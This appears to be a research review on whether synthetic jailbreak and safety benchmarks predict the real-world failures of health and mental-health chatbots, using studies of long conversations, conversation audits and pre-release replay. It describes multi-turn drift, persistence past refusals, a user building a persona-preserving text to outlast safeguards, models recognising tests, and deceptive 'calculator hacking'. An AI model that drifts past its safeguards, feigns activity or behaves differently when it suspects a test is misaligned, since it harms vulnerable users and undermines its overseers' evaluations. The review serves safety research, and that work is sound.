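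A language model labelled the messages. Two researchers then checked by hand every message it had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal. Within the next three messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3% (one passage of the paper gives the second figure as 17%).

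Most of the logs show gradual drift. A typical user began with fiction, physics or personal problems and, with the chatbot's encouragement, came to believe in a discovery, a special power or a conscious chatbot. One user came closer to a jailbreak attempt by asking the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasting the text into new conversations and refining it repeatedly. This user seems to have acted out of attachment to the chatbot, a motive that standard lists of attack tactics would miss.

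Long conversations may cause these failures, but the failures may also lengthen conversations. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. People in distress may also talk for longer whatever the chatbot does.

A failure rate can't be calculated from the logs or the lawsuits because they have no denominator. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides part of one, estimating that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 150,000 in every 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company did not report how many received a harmful reply.

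Cases also enter the record because something went wrong. Someone who called a helpline because a chatbot persuaded them to after 300 messages has no reason to sue, and wouldn't have answered a survey about harm. Moore and colleagues narrowed their sample further by excluding logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Their 9.9% figure comes from chatbots' responses to a few people who came to harm, and the rate among all users who express suicidal thoughts could be far lower.

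### What changes as a conversation grows

A language model normally reads the conversation so far, including its own replies, before each new reply. If it has adopted a persona or given a partial answer, that text becomes a precedent for the next reply. Some attackers exploit this by filling a long history with examples of compliance. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) lists this technique among the threats to chatbots. But the history can also make a model more careful, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 became safer with each turn of Sheoran and Hao's attack.

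The user changes too. A refusal often includes a reason, and the user can learn from it what to leave out or what credentials to claim next time. It is unclear how many ordinary users learn this way. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users barely changed their habits over six months, and that the most active users behaved differently from the start. They did not study refusals, though, and a person who badly wants a particular answer has more reason to adapt than someone looking up a website.

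Starting a new conversation removes the earlier refusals from the text the model reads, unless the chatbot has a memory. Memory can help the user get past the safeguard if it carries over a persona or a claim to be a nurse, but it can help the safeguard if it carries over signs of danger. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could affect conversations that the user thinks are unrelated.

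A user can also spread a request over several days, either deliberately or because the questions occurred to them that way. A safeguard can connect the parts only if it has access to all of them. Hu and colleagues' detector for multi-turn jailbreaks reads at most the latest 24 messages, or about 12 turns. By the end of a conversation as long as OpenAI's 40-turn test, it would no longer have access to a warning sign from the beginning. Researchers also can't connect the parts unless they can link a user's sessions.

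### Tests that vary the length

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its rules after many more messages.

That October, OpenAI reported results on a new set of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. Its latest models remained over 95% reliable. According to Morrin, the accompanying graph shows that the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version stayed more stable. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its tests do not represent average use.

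OpenAI's next results are harder to interpret because the company gave no starting points. In May 2026, it said that an update had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. If the 50% figure means that the share of safe replies rose by half, the earlier share was at most 67%, since the new one cannot exceed 100%. The test was presumably harder than the one from October, so a score of 95% on one set of long conversations does little to predict the score on another.

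Independent researchers have measured the effect of conversation length directly. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 people who had reported harm and had newer models write replies. They then added earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

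In a statistical model that also accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way, every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points and the rate of expressing a bond with the user by about 6. The extra messages lowered how often the chatbot discouraged harm by about 4 points, but had no clear effect on how often it facilitated harm.

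That last result is the most relevant to jailbreaks, because failing to discourage self-harm, though serious, is different from supplying information that the chatbot should withhold. Without the extra messages, GPT-5.4 facilitated self-harm in 0.0% of replies and violence in 0.7%. With rates that low and only 49 excerpts for the two behaviours together, the test could easily have missed a small increase. The users in these logs also weren't necessarily asking for prohibited information, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would respond to someone who kept asking for it over 350 messages.

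The rise from 30.0% to 41.1% is uncertain because the two figures come from partly different conversations. An excerpt could count towards the longer condition only if it had enough earlier messages. Moore and colleagues report a check with a constant set of excerpts for delusional content and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm, where all 40 excerpts came from six people. They also did not test memory between conversations.

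### The arithmetic of asking again

Length also gives users more chances. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A chatbot could therefore refuse 98% of requests and still comply at least once for about a third of the people who ask 20 times. At 5% per try, the chance over 20 tries is 64%.

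Tries within one conversation are not independent, however. The model's earlier refusals are part of its input, and the user changes the request in response to them. The tries also share a topic, a user and a model version, so a request that failed once may nearly always fail. The table shows how much this matters, using invented numbers. In every case, the first try succeeds 2% of the time on average.

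| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries |
|---|---|
| Every try has a 2% chance, independently | 33% |
| The chance rises by half a percentage point after each refusal | 76% |
| The chance halves after each refusal | 4% |
| One request in ten has a 20% chance on every try, and the others never succeed | 10% |

A single-turn test would give the same 2% in all four cases. To tell them apart, a tester has to continue after the refusal and record the success rate at each try, counting only conversations in which no earlier try has succeeded. To identify the last case, the tester also has to repeat each request, because an average across requests doesn't show that a few are likely to succeed.

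When a user regenerates a reply, the model answers the same text again, so these retries are the closest to independent tries. ChatGPT exports a conversation as a tree, with a new branch for each regenerated reply or edited message. Moore and colleagues kept one branch per conversation, which was reasonable for studying how delusions develop but removed many of the retries that a study of persistence would need.

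### Scoring the whole conversation

Morrin argues that mental health tests should assess whole conversations, because most score only a single reply or the final one. A score for the final reply cannot show when the first warning sign appeared, whether the chatbot challenged it, or whether a safe response lasted. Morrin recommends reporting results turn by turn and checking short tests against much longer conversations, since harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

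One proposed measure is the number of turns before the first high-risk sign. The equivalent for jailbreak tests would be the number of turns before the first prohibited answer. Testers could combine this with the lengths of real conversations, much as they can reweight results by tactic. The adjustment would be imperfect because people who continue for 40 turns differ from those who stop after two, and probably want the answer more.

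Lethal information is dangerous whether the chatbot gives it on turn 2 or turn 200, and Morrin agrees that checks on single replies remain essential for acute hazards. But a test that stops at the first refusal and counts it as a success misses what the user does next. Morrin also questions abrupt refusals, citing evidence from psychotherapy and crisis lines that ending contact suddenly can do harm, although nobody has shown this for a particular chatbot rule.

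Morrin suggests that practical limits and computing costs keep tests short, but the costs can be modest. The 28 GPT-5.4 runs in *DelusionEval*, including the long ones, cost about $1,850 with the judge. Privacy was a bigger obstacle. Moore and colleagues could not reliably remove identifying details from the longer conversations, so they did not release them. Simulated conversations avoid that problem, but a simulated user has many more chances to behave unlike a person over hundreds of turns.

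A transcript also can't show a person's mental state, since people in very different states can write similar messages. Morrin therefore proposes that clinicians report suspected episodes, invite patients to donate their transcripts, and link these to health records with consent. This would provide much better evidence about outcomes than press reports of lawsuits. But a register of suspected episodes would still start with people who came to harm, so estimating how often chatbots fail would also require records from users who weren't harmed.

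## Audits of conversations from deployed health chatbots

A company that runs a health chatbot has records of conversations that went well and conversations that went badly, so it can use a random sample to estimate how often the chatbot fails. Stamatis and colleagues did this for Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They also tested Ash on four published benchmarks, so the study has both synthetic and deployment results for the same chatbot.

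Ash has two layers of protection. The conversational model, which Slingshot AI trained on de-identified psychotherapy data and expert annotations, writes the replies and is supposed to give crisis resources, such as the US helpline 988, when it detects a risk. A separate classifier screens only the user's messages, not the model's replies. Its first stage flags any message that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a language model then checks the flagged messages. If the language model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

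### Four benchmarks, without the product's safeguards

For the benchmarks, Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash's conversational model alone, with no classifier, banner or system prompt. They tested several general-purpose models in the same way, running each prompt or script 100 times and using GPT-4o as the judge.

The first benchmark uses 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had ranked by risk, and measures how often a model answers directly. Ash did so 11.3% of the time and GPT-5.1 67.6%. The rate of direct answers is a poor measure of safety because some of the questions are harmless. Ash directly answered only 5.3% of the lowest-risk questions, such as requests for national statistics, while the three GPT-5 models always did. Asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly in 25% of runs and the other models in 74% to 100%. Stamatis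 and colleagues acknowledge that Ash may be avoiding the subject. A chatbot that does so would pass most jailbreak tests without helping people who ask for help.

The second benchmark uses 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The prompts cover suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance use. The researchers ran each prompt as written, then again with one added sentence that gave an innocent reason for the request.

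| Model | Harmful replies, original prompt | Harmful replies, with justification |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.2% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 20.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.0% | 68.7% |

The same sentence roughly tripled the rate of harmful replies for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, doubled it for Ash and slightly lowered it for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3 looked much safer than GPT-5.2 on the original prompts but less safe once the user gave a reason. The effect also depended on the topic. Ash's rate rose from 0.4% to 10.0% on suicide and self-harm but fell from 9.9% to 8.8% on substance use. Reweighting by tactic alone would not account for such differences.

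The justification may not be the only cause of the change. The study's methods section describes it as a follow-up to the chatbot's first reply, which would mean the user was also asking again. A note to the results, however, describes it as an addition to the original prompt. The 3,000 replies per model came from only 30 prompts, so the study's very small p-values are weak evidence of how the models would compare on different prompts.

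The third benchmark, SimpleSafetyTests, consists of plainly unsafe requests. Every model replied safely at least 99.95% of the time, so the test is no longer useful for comparing them.

The fourth reran Schoene and Canca's two jailbreak scripts. The published table covers Ash, GPT-4o and the three GPT-5 models, and at least 98.9% of each model's replies were safe on each script. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score, with 12 unsafe replies out of 1,100 on the suicide script. Each run of that script produces 11 replies, so between 2% and 12% of the 100 runs produced at least one unsafe reply. Stamatis and colleagues report no significant difference between Ash and any other model. However, Ash gave only one unsafe reply on the same script, and the test they name, Fisher's exact test, gives a p-value of about 0.003 for 12 against 1 if the replies are treated as independent.

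GPT-4o's result is the most puzzling. In 2025, the paid version of ChatGPT-4o failed both scripts, but in the rerun GPT-4o gave 895 safe replies out of 900 on the self-harm script. Both tests used GPT-4o, so a newer generation of models can't explain the difference. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o, or the model may behave differently outside ChatGPT. The judge also used its own criterion, whether a reply gave enough information to answer the user's original question. In addition, the script has the user thank the chatbot for a list, which makes little sense after a refusal. The rerun didn't test these explanations separately.

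A model can also score near-perfectly on a scripted jailbreak and still fail often on the same subject. GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies to 29% of the second benchmark's original prompts about suicide and self-harm. The judge counted these replies as harmful if they contained any information that could enable harm or presented harm as normal.

### From 20,000 conversations to three failures

Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 conversations each from September and December 2025. All came from users who had agreed to share their data for research, and each had at least three messages. An LLM judge checked every conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers then sent psychologists the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's classifier had not detected.

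| Step | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the LLM judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already detected by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The drop in flagged conversations doesn't mean that users were in less distress in December. In September, a conversation went to review if any one of its four readings flagged it. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so the December rule required three flags. Under that rule, September would have had 258 flagged conversations.

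In 77 of the 80 confirmed cases, Ash's conversational model gave crisis resources even though the classifier had missed the risk. The three failures all involved self-harm and were fairly mild. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the very end. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline number until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning resources, though it had given them a week earlier and gave them again three days later. That user left feedback saying the urge to self-harm had gone away.

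Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. The 800 flagged conversations are an odd denominator because they include 264 that the psychologists cleared and 456 that they never read. Other denominators give quite different rates.

| Three failures as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 that the judge flagged | 0.38% |
| The 456 the classifier detected plus the 80 confirmed cases it missed | 0.56% |
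| The 80 confirmed cases the classifier missed | 3.75% |

For a user in crisis, the most important rate is the share of risky conversations in which Ash gives no resources. If the judge found nearly all the risky conversations, that share is probably between the values in the last two rows.

### What the random sample changed

The first version of the audit couldn't show whether the judge had missed any conversations it should have flagged, because people reviewed only those it had flagged. In the revised version, psychologists also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6, or 1%. The judge had flagged all 6, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged 5 of the other 594.

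This is much better evidence than before, but it rests on only six cases. The 95% confidence interval for the share of risky conversations that the judge catches is 54.1% to 100%. Ash also got all six right, but the same interval applies, so it could still be failing in up to 46% of risky conversations.

Stamatis and colleagues adjust their count using the lower end of the judge's interval. If the judge catches only 54.1% of risky conversations, the three failures become about 5.5, or 0.028% of the 20,000. This assumes that Ash fails no more often in the risky conversations that the judge misses than in those it catches. It seems more likely that Ash fails more often in the missed ones, since a hint too subtle for the judge to detect may also be too subtle for Ash. However, none of the 318 September conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice was a failure, which is some evidence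 for the assumption. The random sample, which doesn't depend on the judge, had no failures in 600 conversations, so the true rate is probably below 0.5%. That still allows up to 100 failures in 20,000 conversations.

The sample also suggests that many of the classifier's 456 detections were false alarms. If 1% of conversations are risky, the 20,000 should include about 200, far fewer than the 536 in the table above. Three failures in 200 would be 1.5%, although 200 is a rough estimate.

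### Did the benchmarks overstate real failures?

Ash gave harmful replies to 6.2% of the second benchmark's prompts, or 12.3% with a justification, while the audit's headline failure rate was 0.38%. Stamatis and colleagues say only that benchmarks may misestimate real-world safety. Their data don't support a stronger claim, such as that the benchmark made Ash look at least 16 times more dangerous than it is.

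| | Benchmark | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Harmful content in a reply | No crisis resources in a risky conversation |
| Unit | One reply | One conversation |
| System | The conversational model alone | The model, classifier and banner together |
| Topics | Suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, substance use | Suicide and self-harm |
| Users' messages | Chosen to be dangerous | Whatever people typed |

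The most serious difference is in what counts as a failure. If Ash told a user how to self-harm and added a helpline number, it would fail the benchmark and pass the audit. If it refused and gave no number, the results would be reversed. Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn that judging safety by whether a reply mentions a hotline can be misleading.

Even on a single topic, the benchmark and audit rates have little relation to each other. On suicide and self-harm, Ash's benchmark rate was 0.4% with the original prompts, almost the same as the audit's 0.38%, but 10.0% with the justification. The benchmark could therefore seem accurate or 26 times too high, depending on the version of the prompts.

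The audit did not count jailbreak attempts, so it can't show how often Ash's users made them or how often they worked. For a fair comparison, the judge would look for harmful content in the 20,000 conversations and separately mark those in which the user was trying to get it. Even then, the results would apply only to users who had agreed to share their data, and people who try to get prohibited information may be less likely to agree.

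Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company partly funded a fifth. Other researchers can't check the audit because the transcripts are too sensitive to publish. The researchers did count all three debatable cases as failures, which made their own product look worse. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety*, a commentary on the study, compares using a general-purpose model as a therapist to performing surgery with a Swiss Army knife. The benchmarks partly support this criticism, but they tested the general-purpose models without their products' safeguards, and the study didn't audit real conversations with those products.

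### ChatGPT conversations from four countries

Researchers outside a company can get real conversations by asking users to share them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to export them. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The researchers found 15,555 conversations about health, from 754 people. The participants came from a crowdwork website and were mostly young men in India and Pakistan, so the results don't represent those countries' populations.

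Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated each of ChatGPT's health replies, using the previous five turns as context, on how likely it was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be and how good its safeguards were. It then gave each reply an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Each conversation received the score of its worst reply. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classed scores of 3 or below as high-risk.

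Most conversations scored well, with a median of 6 in every country. But 20.6% of conversations in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan were high-risk, and more than half of the health users in each country had at least one. High-risk conversations made up 40% to 48% of those about a condition and its care, 33% to 40% of those about symptoms, and 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information.

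One of the researchers read 128 of the conversations that the judge had marked as high-risk and found a specific fault in every one. ChatGPT gave harmful or incorrect advice in 61, and in 56 it failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. In one case, it recommended diet and exercise to a user whose blood test showed severe anaemia. In another, it advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. The researcher knew the judge's rating and was not described as a clinician, so this is a weaker check than the blind review of Ash. It also can't show how many dangerous replies the judge missed.

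Scoring a conversation by its worst reply makes long conversations look riskier. If each reply had an independent 3% chance of being high-risk, 26% of ten-turn conversations would be rated high-risk. The per-conversation rate is a reasonable measure of what users encounter, but it can't be compared with a benchmark that scores single replies.

The gap is even larger between this study, in which about one in five conversations failed, and the Ash audit, in which about one in 7,000 did, although both used real conversations. ChatGPT may well be less safe than Ash, but most of the gap must come from the different definitions of failure. The Ash audit would not have counted a dangerous dose as a failure unless the conversation also involved suicide or self-harm.

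### The user's history

ChatGPT users often reveal an illness in one conversation and ask for advice in another. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a model extract lasting health-related facts from each person's earlier conversations. They then gave this profile to the judge, which scored the same replies again. They could do this for 5,657 conversations from 427 people. The high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%, and about a quarter of the conversations the judge had first passed became high-risk.

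Scores for fitness advice changed the most. One user asked how to tone their muscles, and ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting. The judge first gave this advice a 6, then lowered the score to 1 when told that the user had had surgery on their small intestine. A synthetic scenario with a single message and no background on the user can't reveal this kind of failure.

Some of the increase may come from the instructions. The second time, the judge had to consider how the user might be vulnerable, which could make it look harder for danger. It could also lower the overall score by a point for a very vulnerable user. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards also got worse, although their scales were unchanged. But the judge gave those ratings after reading the new instructions, so they could be affected too. Giving the judge a different user's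 profile would be a better check. It is also unclear how often ChatGPT could see the earlier conversations, which depends on its memory settings and the date.

### Newer models did not do better

For 14,420 of the conversations, the researchers could identify a single model that wrote the replies. The high-risk rate, scored without the user's profile, rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries.

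| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same rate, so most of the rise came at the two ends of the series. GPT-5.2 had a lower rate than GPT-5.1 in each country, but it accounted for only 30 to 282 conversations per country. Smaller models did worse than their full-sized counterparts. GPT-5-mini's rate was 30% to 41%, compared with 19% to 24% for GPT-5.

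The trend remained after the researchers adjusted for country and type of question, so different questions don't seem to explain it. It also appeared when the same people used both models. Among 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, 19.0% of conversations with GPT-5 were high-risk, compared with 27.8% with GPT-5.1. However, people may have asked riskier questions as they came to trust ChatGPT. They may also have had longer conversations, which would raise the rate because each conversation was rated by its worst reply. Newer models may also refuse less often, and a refusal contains little for the judge to criticise. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT.

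Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests mostly show newer models doing better. This is compatible with the findings from the donated conversations, because the companies' tests concentrate on crises such as suicide, while most of the donated conversations were about ordinary medical matters. A company's models could get better at responding to emergencies while their advice on medicines got riskier.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that synthetic tests are likely to miss the harms they found. This is plausible, but they did not check this by running a synthetic test on the same models. The comparison would be feasible, since their scoring method came from a study with invented user profiles.

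These audits also did not count jailbreak attempts. Of the 128 high-risk conversations examined in one audit, the chatbot gave doses of prescription drugs without safeguards in 18 and endorsed unhealthy behaviour in 21. Jailbreak tests assume that users have to push a chatbot to get such answers. The study doesn't report whether these users had pushed for them or simply asked.

### What people ask

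A test of a health chatbot should cover the subjects that real users raise. The best evidence on these subjects comes from *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot from January 2026. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, and about 45% were in English.

General health information made up just over 40% of the conversations. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions, and the researchers consider this a minimum because someone who asks about a drug's side effects may be taking it. Among questions about symptoms, 33% were about new or unexpected ones, 13% about laboratory or scan results, and 7% about the safety of medicines. Among questions about existing conditions, the most common subject was medicines, supplements and treatments, at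 19%.

One in seven of the personal questions about symptoms or conditions was about someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. A test in which users ask only about themselves would miss these questions. A parent asking for a child's dose may be more insistent and less well informed about the symptoms. Questions about symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night. The usual safe reply is to see a doctor, which is least useful at those hours, so users may be more inclined to ask again.

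These figures could help testers weight their requests by subject, but they don't cover users' tactics. To protect users' privacy, Microsoft's system replaced each conversation with a short summary before the analysis, and no researcher read the originals. If a user asked four times for a dose of a sedative and claimed to be a nurse, the summary would probably mention only the request. The classification also has no category for jailbreak attempts. The sample included only conversations whose main topic was health, so the system might have classified a request for medical information inside a story as creative writing and excluded it.

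### Published counts of jailbreak attempts

No preprint on a deployed health chatbot appears to give the number of jailbreak attempts by its users. A company may have released a count elsewhere, such as in a news interview or a report to customers.

The closest substitute is a study from medical education. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) used 158 conversations from 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise on simulated patients. Two annotators labelled each of the 2,302 messages as a jailbreak attempt or not. The researchers trained a detector on 147 conversations and tested it on the other 11. They don't state how many of the 281 messages in those 11 conversations were attempts, but their accuracy figures fit only a count of 61, or about 22%.

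That figure would be a bad estimate for patients. Eleven conversations are very few, and the students were using the platform during its initial evaluation, when they may have enjoyed trying to break it. The definition was also broad. It covered unprofessional or irrelevant messages that steered the simulated patient off its task, so getting the patient to talk about football could have counted.

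Researchers have published findings from the logs of deployed health chatbots on subjects other than jailbreak attempts. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (Adepoju, Omolaiye and colleagues, 2026) analysed the delivery of 98,607 messages that a WhatsApp chatbot sent to 3,696 mothers in Nigeria. It found a failure that no test of the model could have detected. WhatsApp blocks ordinary messages from a business more than 24 hours after the user last wrote. As a result, an offer to speak to a medical professional reached only 0.3% of the mothers whose 24 hours had run out. The researchers estimate that sending it in a format WhatsApp had approved in advance would have reached more than 80%.

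Companies have little reason to publish counts of jailbreak attempts. Reiter notes in the blog post *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that they treat usage data as commercially sensitive. The UK and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices, but he knows of no comparable rule for chatbots. He suggests creating one and making it easy for users to report problems.

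Reiter also describes two sources of evidence that don't depend on companies' chat logs. In a trial of a Google system, 100 real patients used a chatbot before an appointment while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a session but stepped in with a correction or extra safety information for three patients. In Denmark, researchers searched psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 and found 38 cases in which a chatbot had harmed a patient, fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients. But clinicians can only write down what patients tell them, and many patients may never have used a chatbot, so the rate among chatbot users could be considerably higher.

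## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real conversations

An audit finds failures only after a chatbot has reached the public. A developer with logs from an older model can look for them sooner by giving a new model the same conversations before its release. Anthropic did this for suicide and self-harm, using conversations that users had shared as feedback. OpenAI did it with a method called Deployment Simulation, and also checked its forecasts after release. It announced the method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the full results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). This is the most direct public test of whether pre-release evaluations predict real use, but it covers general ChatGPT conversations, not health.

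### How the forecast works

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
3. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the live product.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. An LLM judge with fixed instructions then labels every reply for each kind of failure on a list, and the share that fails becomes the forecast.
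5. After release, the same judge labels the new model's replies to real users.

Because the same judge works on both sides, a good forecast shows that replay predicts the judge's labels, which may not match actual harm.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats and conversations with attachments. Both omissions matter for health because people may choose a temporary chat for an embarrassing question and often attach test results or a photo of a rash.

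The list had 20 kinds of failure, none of which was dangerous medical advice. The closest were unsafe help with self-harm, "mental health" (reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs) and "emotional reliance" (encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot).

### How well the forecasts held up

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that the new model would fail as often as the old one.

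The challenging prompts covered nine kinds of failure. Over three releases, that gives 27 cases for checking whether a forecast got the direction of change right.

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Replay correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Replay predicted the large changes much better than the challenging prompts did, but three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so they couldn't predict the direction of a change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers finalized their forecasts before seeing the outcome.

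None of the 13 involved self-harm, because the self-harm rate never changed that much. Each method was right about two of the three smaller changes in self-harm.

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold in its forecast rates, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without such differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

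Replay came closer than a forecast of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It came closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and for only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. The average score also depends heavily on a few common failures, such as fabricated facts, so it is a poor measure of accuracy on rare ones.

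For the three kinds of failure closest to health, no change was the better forecast each time. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.4 in real use | Replay | No change | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 | not available |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 | not available |

The order for self-harm could easily be due to chance, since 3.7 per 100,000 is at most about 26 replies in a sample of 700,000. The error on emotional reliance is much too large to be chance, because the real rate rose about 2.5-fold and replay did not predict the increase.

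The claim in OpenAI's announcement that the GPT-5.4 forecasts were registered in advance needs some qualification. The researchers filed a first set before the release in March 2026, then improved the software and filed a second set on 20 April, the day before they looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected a mistake that had made the challenging prompts seem worse than they were. The correction raised the p-value for replay's advantage over those prompts from 0.006 to 0.047, and Williams and colleagues say the final result shouldn't count as confirmatory. The p-value had been 0.13 with the forecasts filed before release.

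### What the result means for synthetic attacks

This study did not include any synthetic jailbreak tests, so it is not evidence that they fail to predict real use. Replay forecast behaviour better than a set of prompts that came from real users and that OpenAI had selected for difficulty. OpenAI warns in its description of GPT-5.4 that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use.

Turning those scores into rates also took some guesswork, because the researchers fitted a line for each kind of failure to results from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

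Choosing prompts for difficulty can make a test a poor forecast even when the wording comes from real users. Synthetic attacks are usually chosen for difficulty too, and their wording is invented, so they would probably have forecast overall rates even less accurately, though this is an inference. However, tests with an adaptive attacker measure how well a model resists when the user responds to its refusals, which neither method in the study measures.

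### Evaluation awareness

Another possible advantage of replay over invented tests is that the model is less likely to recognise it as a test. Williams and colleagues showed whole conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also checked how often GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test while reasoning about its reply.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Test mentioned in the model's reasoning |
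|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming, such as deception and sabotage | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| Coding, mathematics and question-answering benchmarks | 98.9–100% | 0% |

None of these was a jailbreak test. The detector relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a particular name. A simulated patient's question about a sedative contains fewer of these cues, so we can't assume the 99% figure holds for health tests.

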